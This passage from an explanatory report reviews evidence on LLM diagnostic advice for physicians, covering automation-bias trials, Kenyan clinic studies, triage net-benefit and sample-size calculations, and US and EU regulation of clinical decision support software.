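Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised test with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary resources. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

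Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 points after adjustment (range 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages appear to include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the group given flawed advice scored about 28 points lower on the other three. The gap was probably larger among physicians who read the bad advice, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT. Every physician had access to a model, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice left them worse off than no advice.

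Citations can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions without an LLM and then with one, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model's answer came with a supporting citation, the physicians adopted correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34%, but resisted wrong advice 35% of the time, down from 92%.

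Applying the formula to these rates shows that the same citations can help or harm, depending on how strong the model is. In 100 cases, a strong model might be right in 25 where the doctor is wrong, and wrong in 5 where the doctor is right. For a weak model, those numbers might be 10 and 15.

| Change in right answers per 100 cases | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model | +8 | +16 |
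| Weak model | +2 | −2 |

The physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer. Some may have found a source convincing because they already believed the answer, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference.

Doctors can also make the same mistake as a model without seeing its advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) studied 13 Spanish family doctors in 260 consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and generated possible diagnoses, but the doctors could see them in only about half. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its mistake 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see it and 38.8% if not. Most of these shared mistakes would therefore have happened without the advice, and the 17-point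 difference could be due to chance. Seeing the assistant's suggestions also raised the share of consultations in which the doctor's top three diagnoses included the correct one from 62.3% to 74.6%, though the doctors could not look anything up and one of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

RheumNow reports a randomised trial of Prof. Valmed, an LLM tool, in rheumatology. Doctors took 94 seconds per case with the tool, compared with 206 without it. They were no more accurate, but they were more confident, which gives them less reason to check.

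Explanations don't reliably protect doctors from biased advice. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment in which visual explanations failed to prevent the harm. Warnings look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians read recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark score and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other LLMs, and scored 7.6 points higher (range 1.4 to 13.9).

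A model can probably spot planted errors more easily than another model's own mistakes, because it may make the same mistakes itself. In the triage conversations described earlier, the models agreed with one another much more than with the reference.

### Harmful recommendations in Kenyan clinics

Two studies of real patients, rather than test cases, come from Penda Health, a private network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma, see most of the patients. In 2024 the clinics added AI Consult, a tool based on GPT-4o, to their electronic records.

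In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024 in which the officer had clicked a button for the model's advice. The advice agreed with local guidelines 99% of the time, but it contained invented or inaccurate material in 3.4% of cases, for example when the model read "FGC" (fair general condition) as female genital circumcision. The officers did not change their notes in 62% of the consultations.

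| | Consultations |
|---|---|
| Safety concern in the officer's first notes | 547 (37%) |
| Advice led the officer to remove or reduce the risk | 118 (8.0%) |
| Model made an actively harmful recommendation | 115 (7.8%) |
| Harmful recommendation reached the final notes | 67 (4.6%) |

The reviewers rated 37 of the 115 harmful recommendations as major concerns and 78 as minor. Officers adopted 25 of the 115 fully and 42 partly. The most common problem was an unsuitable medicine. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the advice.

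Officers followed 58% of the harmful recommendations, while good advice reduced only 22% of the risks in their own notes. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that officers were much more likely to act on harmful guidance, but the comparison is uneven. When the researchers re-examined the major concerns, they found that most were omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment the officer had already written down. Officers "follow" that advice by leaving their plan unchanged, but have to change the plan to benefit from a good correction. The 58% therefore includes officers' own mistakes that the model failed to catch.

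The reviewers' judgments also varied, and one reviewer raised 10 of the 37 major concerns. More patients had a risk reduced (118) than had a harmful recommendation in their final notes (67), but these counts don't reflect how serious each risk was. There was no comparison group, so the counts can't show whether the tool helped overall.

### A randomised trial with 9,691 patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of a newer version of AI Consult, which read the notes automatically and showed a green, yellow or red signal. The researchers randomised the 103 clinical officers instead of the patients, because officers would remember what they had learned from the tool when they saw their next patient. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

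The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needing emergency or higher-level care, or suffering an adverse event such as a missed diagnosis. Physicians judged each event without knowing which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the model and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) when officers worked without it. The odds ratio, which divides the odds of failure with the model by the odds without it, was about 1.08 from these raw counts and 0.77 after adjustment (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). A ratio below 1 means the odds of failure were lower with the model.

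The two figures can differ in direction because the groups had different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the model's group and 401 in the other, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. A made-up example with two clinics shows how such an uneven mix can reverse a result.

| Treatment failures | With the model | Without the model |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
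| Clinic with healthier patients | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 6 of 600 (1.0%) |
| **Both clinics** | **31 of 1,200 (2.6%)** | **22 of 1,000 (2.2%)** |

The model's group does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients came from the clinic with sicker patients. The adjusted analysis lets the underlying failure rate differ between clinics and between officers, which also stops a few busy officers from dominating the result.

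The adjusted figure is therefore the fairer one, but it doesn't establish a benefit, because it is compatible with anything from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher odds. The model may have prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a drop in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, and later simulations suggested that detecting modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. The estimates favoured the model in 14 of the 16 clinics, but the statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, so the 14 results are not independent evidence of a benefit.

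The analysis also leaves out 90 patients whom staff could not reach, 61 of them in the model's group, and 254 consultations that did not follow the trial's rules. Because there were only 196 failures, these exclusions could shift the result a little.

Officers often did not fully follow good advice here either. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 91.8% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The experts considered the officers' response justified in 28.4% of cases.

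The officers with the model did write better notes. Their odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high, and their odds for an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But they could copy the model's text into the notes, so this is weaker evidence of better care than it looks. In a World Bank study, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), physicians who reviewed a selection of records afterwards saw some improvements in care with an LLM. But checks by on-site physicians and with laboratory tests showed no significant average improvement.

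Fourteen patients in the model's group and 17 in the other group died or were admitted to hospital, too few to compare the groups on serious harm. Reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool.

### From clinics to hospital wards

Ruth would probably not have been in the Kenyan trial, which excluded patients who needed immediate stabilisation or referral. Only 1.5% of its patients were over 55, and about 60% had a fever or an infection. A clinical officer made most decisions in one short visit, while Ruth's doctors revised theirs through the night. Ward patients face more serious errors, so good advice could help them more. But their records are longer, which makes models less accurate, and bad advice can do them more harm. Ward doctors also have senior colleagues who may catch their mistakes or the model's.

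No completed randomised trial appears to have measured how ward patients fare when their doctors use an LLM's advice on diagnosis or treatment. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies of LLMs in medicine that found only 19 randomised trials among the studies using real-world data.

Most of the hospital trials so far concern paperwork. The University of Pennsylvania is enrolling ward doctors in a trial where an LLM drafts their handoff notes for the next doctor, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Structured Handoff Using Intelligent Framework for Transitions Trial*. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* describes a completed pilot at Kyoto University Hospital that measured the quality of doctors' documentation and the time they spent on it. The Mayo Clinic withdrew a planned trial of LLM-assisted discharge summaries on its cardiology services. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's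 *The Accuracy and Efficacy of Large Language Model Written Hospital Course Summaries* lists a similar trial that has not started enrolling.

Other hospital studies have compared models with doctors without letting the doctors see the advice. Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal large language models versus physicians for real-world inpatient diagnosis*, found that models beat the diagnoses recorded on the ward in 60% to 80% of cases, depending on the model. This result suggests that $x$ is large, but it can't predict the effect on patients because the formula also depends on $u$ and $v$, which the study didn't measure.

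The closest evidence to live use in a hospital comes from a four-week pilot of SHAKED, a system that combines several LLMs, in a large emergency department. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) reports that staff introduced it safely but used it less and less during the pilot.

The trial whose tasks are most like the decisions in Ruth's case is due to finish in December 2026. According to Tundra Space's *Effects of Agent-assisted, LLM-assisted and Traditional Workflows on Diagnosis and Management Planning*, 180 participants will work through hospital admissions with an AI agent, an ordinary LLM or neither. They will name the main and secondary diagnoses, choose the next tests or treatments and decide whom to consult. The trial will measure the quality of their answers and the time they take, but not patient outcomes, because they will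 work on a study platform.

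## How accurate a model must be before its use is safe

No completed trial shows how ward patients fare when their doctors use an LLM's advice, so a hospital considering an LLM has to judge it mostly by test scores. A pass mark such as 95% accuracy is a poor safety standard because accuracy gives a missed emergency and a false alarm the same weight.

### The treatment threshold and net benefit

The treatment threshold is the probability of illness above which acting is better than waiting. In triage, acting means handling the patient as an emergency. Suppose a hospital decides that one missed emergency is as bad as $r$ false alarms. The threshold is then

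$$p_t=\frac{1}{1+r}$$

If $r$ is 19, the hospital considers one miss as bad as 19 false alarms, and the threshold is 1 in 20, or 5%. Among 20 patients who each have a 5% chance of an emergency, on average one has an emergency and 19 don't. Treating all 20 as emergencies therefore prevents one miss and causes 19 false alarms, so the benefit equals the harm.

Net benefit is a score that uses the same ratio. It counts the emergencies a model catches and subtracts its false alarms at a discount:

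$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{\text{emergencies caught}}{n}-\frac{\text{false alarms}}{n}\times\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

Here $n$ is the number of patients, and the last fraction is 1/19 at a 5% threshold. Suppose 1,000 people arrive, 50 of them with emergencies, and the hospital is choosing between two models. Model A has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 96%. Model B has a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 80%.

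| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies caught | 35 | 48 |
| Emergencies missed | 15 | 2 |
| False alarms | 38 | 190 |
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 80.8% |
| Net benefit | 0.035 − 0.038/19 = **0.033** | 0.048 − 0.190/19 = **0.038** |

Model A is far more accurate, but Model B has the higher net benefit. Per 1,000 arrivals, B catches 13 more emergencies than A but raises 152 more false alarms. Those false alarms count as much as eight missed emergencies, so B's net benefit is higher by the equivalent of five emergencies. A program that sent everybody to the waiting room would be more accurate than either model, at 95%, but its net benefit would be 0.

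Model A misses 13 more emergencies than the other model but raises 152 fewer false alarms, or about 12 fewer for each extra missed emergency. It is therefore the better choice for a hospital that considers a missed emergency as bad as fewer than about 12 false alarms.

| One missed emergency is as bad as | Threshold | Model A | Model B | Treat everyone as an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 false alarms | 16.7% | 0.027 | 0.010 | −0.140 |
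| 10 false alarms | 9.1% | 0.031 | 0.029 | −0.045 |
| 19 false alarms | 5.0% | 0.033 | 0.038 | 0 |
| 100 false alarms | 1.0% | 0.035 | 0.046 | 0.041 |

At a ratio of 100 to 1, a hospital would do better to treat everyone as an emergency than to use Model A. In practice it would run out of beds, which shows a weakness of the method, because the harm from a false alarm varies. On a quiet morning a false alarm means an unnecessary blood test, but in a full department it may delay care for a real emergency. Yamin and colleagues accept that no ratio is right for everyone, and that a crowded city department and a remote clinic could reasonably choose different ones.

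Net benefit also makes published results easier to compare. Suppose 5% of a department's arrivals are emergencies, and missing one counts as much as 19 false alarms. ChatGPT Health, which caught 48% of emergencies in testing and raised false alarms in about 10% of other cases, would then have a net benefit of 0.019. The three newer models that Yamin and colleagues tested would score at least 0.033, even with the worst combination of their results.

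A hospital can replace a model's default threshold with its own. Yamin and colleagues suggest that its clinicians review a modest sample of local cases and state, as a ratio, how much worse one kind of error is than the other. Software then finds the probability cut-off that gives the lowest total of weighted errors on those cases. This works even when a model's probabilities are systematically too high or too low, as most of them were in this study. It fails if the model ranks patients badly, or if the relationship between its estimates and the real risk changes after the sample is taken.

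### Errors that add up along the pathway

A patient needs several correct decisions in a row. If LLaMA3-8B's errors on the three IPDS tasks were independent, the share of patients for whom it got triage, diagnosis and treatment all right would be

$$0.603\times0.493\times0.648\approx0.19$$

The errors are almost certainly not independent, because some patients are easier than others at every step. Suppose a model is right at each step 80% of the time for the easy half of its patients and 40% for the hard half, an average of 60%. Multiplying the three 60% averages gives 22%, but the model would get all three steps right for 29% of patients if its errors were independent within each half.

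The three IPDS scores alone are not enough to calculate the share of patients with three correct answers. That share could be as high as 49.3%, if every patient with a correct diagnosis also had the other two answers right, or as low as zero. Chen and colleagues would have to count those patients, which is easy to do with their data and more informative than three separate averages.

Assuming that the steps are independent is still useful for showing how accurate each one must be. For 95% of patients to pass through three steps without an error, each step must be 98.3% accurate. With ten steps, each must be 99.5% accurate.

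A series of decisions can be less accurate than it would be if the errors were independent, because a later step may rely on an earlier wrong answer. MAP's diagnosis agent receives the triage agent's choice, so a wrong unit could lead to a wrong diagnosis. But hospitals also have steps that correct errors. Ruth's ward doctor revised the previous evening's diagnosis, so an early mistake by a model would not necessarily have affected her treatment.

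How well staff review protects patients depends on who checks the model's recommendations. In the first Kenyan study, the clinical officers stopped only about 42% of the harmful ones. A hospital that relies on its staff to catch a model's errors should first measure what share they catch.

### How many cases a safety claim needs

Suppose a hospital tests a model on 100 patients and finds no severe errors. The true rate of severe errors could still be well above zero. If the rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that remains plausible, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

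$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Finding no severe errors in 100 test cases is compatible with a severe error rate of up to 3%. If the claim is about missed emergencies, only emergencies count towards the sample size, so when 5% of arrivals are emergencies, the test needs 20 times as many patients.

| Claim: the model misses fewer than | Emergencies needed, with none missed | Arrivals needed |
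|---|---|---|
| 3% of emergencies | 100 | 2,000 |
| 1% of emergencies | 300 | 6,000 |
| 0.1% of emergencies | 3,000 | 60,000 |

A single miss raises the requirement, because the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7.

Most studies of real records are too small to show that severe errors are rare enough for safe use. Brodeur and colleagues tested o1 on 76 emergency patients, so even if it had made no severe errors, they could not have ruled out a rate of about 4%. The Kenyan trial is much stronger evidence. Reviewers attributed no deaths or hospital admissions to the tool among the 4,693 patients analysed in the model's group, which puts the upper limit on the rate of such harm at about 1 in 1,600. That limit assumes the reviewers could recognise such cases, and it applies to mostly young outpatients.

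The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. The 64 emergencies in the main analysis by Yamin and colleagues are versions of only four written cases. If a model caught all 64, the formula would put its miss rate below about 5%, but four successes are compatible with a miss rate of up to 53%.

Updating a model weakens the evidence that it is safe, because the error-free cases came from the old version. A hospital can repeat a test on stored records within days, but it can't quickly repeat a study that followed thousands of patients.

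### How often hospital doctors are wrong

These numbers can be compared with the error rates of hospital staff. The best-known study of those rates is by Auerbach, Lee and colleagues (2024), *Diagnostic errors in hospitalized adults who died or were transferred to intensive care*. Pairs of physicians reviewed the records of 2,428 patients at 29 US academic hospitals and found a missed or delayed diagnosis in 23% of them. They judged that a diagnostic error contributed to harm or death in 17.8% of all the patients, and to the deaths of 6.6% of those who died.

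These patients had done badly, so errors were probably more common among them than on an ordinary ward. *Adverse diagnostic events in hospitalised patients* (Dalal et al., 2024) estimated that, among all general medicine patients at one US hospital, about 7.2% had a harmful diagnostic error and 1.1% had a severely harmful one. A hospital would need about 270 patients with no severe error to show that a model severely harms fewer than 1.1%.

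Neither figure can be converted into an accuracy score for doctors. A doctor who first suspects pneumonia and corrects the diagnosis that afternoon has made no error by these definitions, but would be marked wrong on a test that grades the first answer. The reviewers also knew how each patient's stay had ended, which makes mistakes easier to see.

The human baseline is different for other decisions. Sax and colleagues estimated that staff mistriage about a third of emergency patients. Physicians rated about 5% of recorded intensive care actions as potentially harmful.

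Barish, Auerbach and Ranji write in *The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis* (2026) that diagnostic errors in hospital usually happen because doctors are slow to consider the right diagnosis, overlook complications, or order or interpret tests badly. A model's list of possibilities could plausibly help with the first two. It would help less when nobody has ordered the test that matters, unless the model recommends that test.

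### What counts as safe enough

A hospital or regulator could set an absolute limit on severe harm, require the model to be no worse than the clinicians on duty, or require it to improve patients' outcomes in a trial. Models A and B fare differently under each of these standards.

Under an absolute limit of one missed emergency per 1,000 arrivals, Model A, which misses 15, and Model B, which misses two, would both fail. But triage staff who identify 66% of the sickest patients, the figure from the US study, would miss 17, so the limit would exclude two models that are safer than the staff. An absolute limit makes more sense where a model acts without anyone checking, or where the existing service is already very safe. Current models would probably struggle to meet a strict limit for treatment advice. Sivanathan and colleagues report that in NOHARM, the benchmark of actions that experts rated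 in advance, model errors could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. About three-quarters of the errors were omissions, so a model that never recommended anything dangerous could still fail.

Both models pass a "no worse than staff" test on sensitivity when compared with the same 66%, even though Model A misses nearly a third of emergencies. Whether Model A is good enough depends on which patients it misses. Replacing the nurses with it would change little if it misses the same patients they do. But if it misses different ones, the two together would catch far more emergencies than either alone, which is an argument for using both.

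A comparison with clinicians also requires choosing which clinicians to use. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) suggested two options for open-ended answers: a panel whose consensus reflects the standard of care, or "a median clinician in practice" (Innolitics, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026). The panel is a much higher standard. Digital Health Insights points out that it is unclear how an average-clinician standard would fit with legal liability when a patient is harmed.

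A trial with patient outcomes settles more than either comparison, because it includes what clinicians do with the advice. It also needs many patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of bad outcomes from $p_1$ to $p_2$, each group needs roughly

$$n\approx\frac{7.85\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Detecting a fall in an outcome's rate from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300 patients per group, and detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% takes about 10,800. Randomising clinicians instead of patients, as the Kenyan trial did, increases the number of patients needed. Trials this large usually take so long that the developer has already replaced the model by the time the results are published.

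It seems reasonable to let a model offer a second opinion once it matches good clinicians on the hospital's own records, and to ask for evidence about patient outcomes before it changes who gets seen first.

### What US rules require

US law excludes some decision support software from the definition of a medical device, so companies can sell it without FDA review. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document from January, explains how the agency interprets this exclusion. Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out the four conditions that software must meet:

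- It doesn't process a medical image or a signal from a laboratory test or monitor.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, instead of relying on it.

The four conditions for exempting software from FDA review concern what the software is for and whether a clinician can check it, and none of them sets an accuracy figure. If a tool met all four, a company could in principle sell it without FDA review even if it were usually wrong.

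The FDA's 2026 guidance is more lenient than its 2022 version, which treated software that gives only one recommendation as a device. The FDA now intends not to enforce that rule when only one option is "clinically appropriate", a term it illustrates with examples but does not define. A tool that lists five diagnoses for Ruth's physician fits the exclusion better than one that enters a single diagnosis in her record. The new version also drops the earlier discussion of automation bias, although trials keep finding it. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the guidance doesn't specifically mention artificial intelligence.

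Triage software is less likely to be exempt from FDA oversight. Software that predicts an event within the next 24 hours, such as a heart attack, is still regulated. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that urgency can now keep software from meeting the fourth condition for exemption, because a clinician who must decide at once may have no time to review the basis for the advice. But the guidance doesn't define when a decision becomes time-critical. A model that assigns urgency levels at the front desk probably counts as time-critical, while one that suggests a department an hour later might not.

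The August discussion paper covers generative AI that counts as a device. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a grid whose axes are how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong answer would do. According to Innolitics, the paper's examples treat advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy as low risk and advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain as high risk, although both are only information. Needless escalation also counts as harm, so a model can't pass by sending everyone to the emergency department.

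Companies would need more evidence for products higher on the grid. They would first run benchmarks on the finished product, not just on the language model inside it, then confirm the results in one of five ways, from a test on old records to a prospective study. They would set their pass marks in advance, but the paper proposes no figure and leaves the number of cases as a question for the public. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) compares this testing to how doctors are evaluated.

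FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is not binding. It states that it is not even draft guidance and sets no expectations about evidence. The comment period closed on 19 October 2026, and according to RAPS's *GenAI*, the agency received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice.

### What European rules require

Annex III of the European Union's AI Act lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as a high-risk use of AI, alongside systems that prioritise emergency calls. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* explains that AI in medical devices is also high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment.

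High-risk systems must keep automatic logs, come with instructions for use and allow effective human oversight. They must also reach an "appropriate level of accuracy", according to *High-risk AI systems*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, which gives no number. Developers therefore have to argue for a level themselves. As with Models A and B, they would need to weigh the harms of different errors as a ratio and compare the system with current care.

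These duties don't apply yet because a regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems on the Annex III list and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Triage software that is also a medical device could belong to either group.

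Until then, the medical device rules apply. The *AI Digital Health Newsletter* from MedTech Europe, the industry's trade body, reports that medical technology will eventually have to satisfy both these rules and the AI Act. That could change under a pending proposal, described in Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, that would make the device rules the main framework and give the AI Act a limited role.

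### Loosening supervision in stages

Since nobody can prove that a model rarely makes severe errors until it has been used on many patients, one approach is to supervise it closely at first and relax the supervision as evidence grows. Utah is trying this in a pilot described in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). The pilot began in October and lets an AI from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of skin treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, checks decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then reviews a weekly sample.

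If a model makes no severe errors in the first 100 patients, the formula for clean cases puts the upper limit on its severe error rate at 3%. After 500 patients without a severe error, the limit is 0.6%. That may well be enough evidence for decisions about acne creams, which seldom do severe harm, but it would not be enough for triage. If 5% of 500 arrivals were emergencies, the model would be tested on only 25 of them, and even if it caught all 25, it could still miss up to 11% of emergencies.

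A hospital could collect more evidence before the first stage through shadow deployment, one of the five methods in the FDA paper. The model assesses patients as they arrive, but staff never see its answers. A department with 200 arrivals a day, 10 of them emergencies, would collect 300 emergencies in a month without risk to anyone. The main work is deciding afterwards which patients really were emergencies. Shadow deployment can't measure how staff respond to the model's advice.

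In its paper, the FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a study before launch covers only one version of a model, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics helps companies get devices through FDA review, and it says openly that the change would save them money. It is right about rare errors, which only show up across thousands of patients. But monitoring finds a failure only after it has happened to somebody, and only if the hospital hears about it, which it may not if a patient sent home because of the model's mistake goes to a different hospital.

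Supervision can also weaken without anyone deciding to relax it. A physician who has approved 90 sound prescriptions in a row is likely to read the 91st less carefully. A staged scheme therefore needs a way to test the reviewers, for example by planting known errors. It also needs a rule for tightening supervision again after a severe error or a model update.

### Whether models can act alone

Sivanathan and colleagues argue that no language model is ready to triage patients by itself. In their view, the models have enough medical knowledge but don't look for what a patient has left out. They cite a simulated test in which models given the complete history identified the correct diagnosis 97.5% of the time. In their example of an incomplete history, a 41-year-old woman tells a triage tool that she has had a headache since yesterday. She doesn't mention that it peaked within seconds and was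 the worst of her life, which would suggest a bleed around the brain. The tool doesn't ask about either and advises routine follow-up.

A randomised study of 1,298 members of the public tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ on written medical scenarios. Given the scenarios directly, the models identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who described the same scenarios to the models in their own words identified it in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than participants without AI. The models are old, and the participants were acting out a scenario rather than actually ill, but newer models would have to improve a great deal to close a 60-point gap.

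Sivanathan and colleagues also object that the successful studies left out high-risk patients. AMIE, Google's conversational diagnostic system, took histories from 100 patients at an urgent care clinic, but clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and a physician watched every conversation and could stop it. They call this design responsible but point out that it provides little evidence about unscreened patients.

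Sivanathan and colleagues' explanation for the failure is more debatable. They blame training, which rewards probable and agreeable text and never teaches a model that missing a catastrophe is worse than ordering an unneeded scan. Yet Yamin and colleagues found that capable models do shift their decisions when a prompt states how much worse one error is than the other. Both could be right if instructions can correct a model's threshold for acting but can't make it ask the questions it omits. The Yamin study didn't test questioning, because its cases already contained the important facts. The missing questions may also be fixable. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a randomised study of 13,917 people in which AI agents that conducted a systematic interview before diagnosing did better than agents that let the user lead. They add that the study consisted of everyday illnesses, so it doesn't cover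 rare catastrophes.

They propose three requirements for tests of autonomous triage:

- The test must hold back facts on purpose and vary how many, to show whether the model asks for them.
- The score must penalise missed dangerous conditions more than unnecessary referrals, but still count both.
- Simulated patients must prove realistic, which includes showing that results with them predict results with real ones.

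The third is the hardest because it requires a study with real patients before anyone can trust the simulator. Autonomous triage would need careful trials even if every simulation went well.

That is part of the case for starting trials now. Brodeur and colleagues call the need for prospective trials urgent, and a hospital that waits continues with current practice, in which about one in 14 general medicine patients has a harmful diagnostic error. Barish and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 12% of US physicians already used AI to help with diagnosis, and they expect the share has grown since. Without trials, that use will continue and nobody will measure it.

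The strongest objection to a trial is that it exposes patients to a tool that might harm them, and that ward patients are sicker than the Kenyan outpatients. This is a strong reason not to let a model discharge patients or set their place in the queue, but a much weaker one against a trial in which doctors form their own opinion before reading the model's list and remain responsible for the decision. Sivanathan and colleagues exclude tools used in this second way from their argument.

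Barish and colleagues suggest similar limits for everyday use. They recommend models as a second opinion on puzzling cases, after the physician has written a short summary of the patient. They advise against using models in time-sensitive emergencies, or for questions about drug doses, drug interactions and a hospital's own guidelines. Under those rules, Ruth's doctors could have asked a model on her first evening which complications of a gallstone to watch for, but at six the next morning, when her blood pressure was falling, they should have called for help instead.
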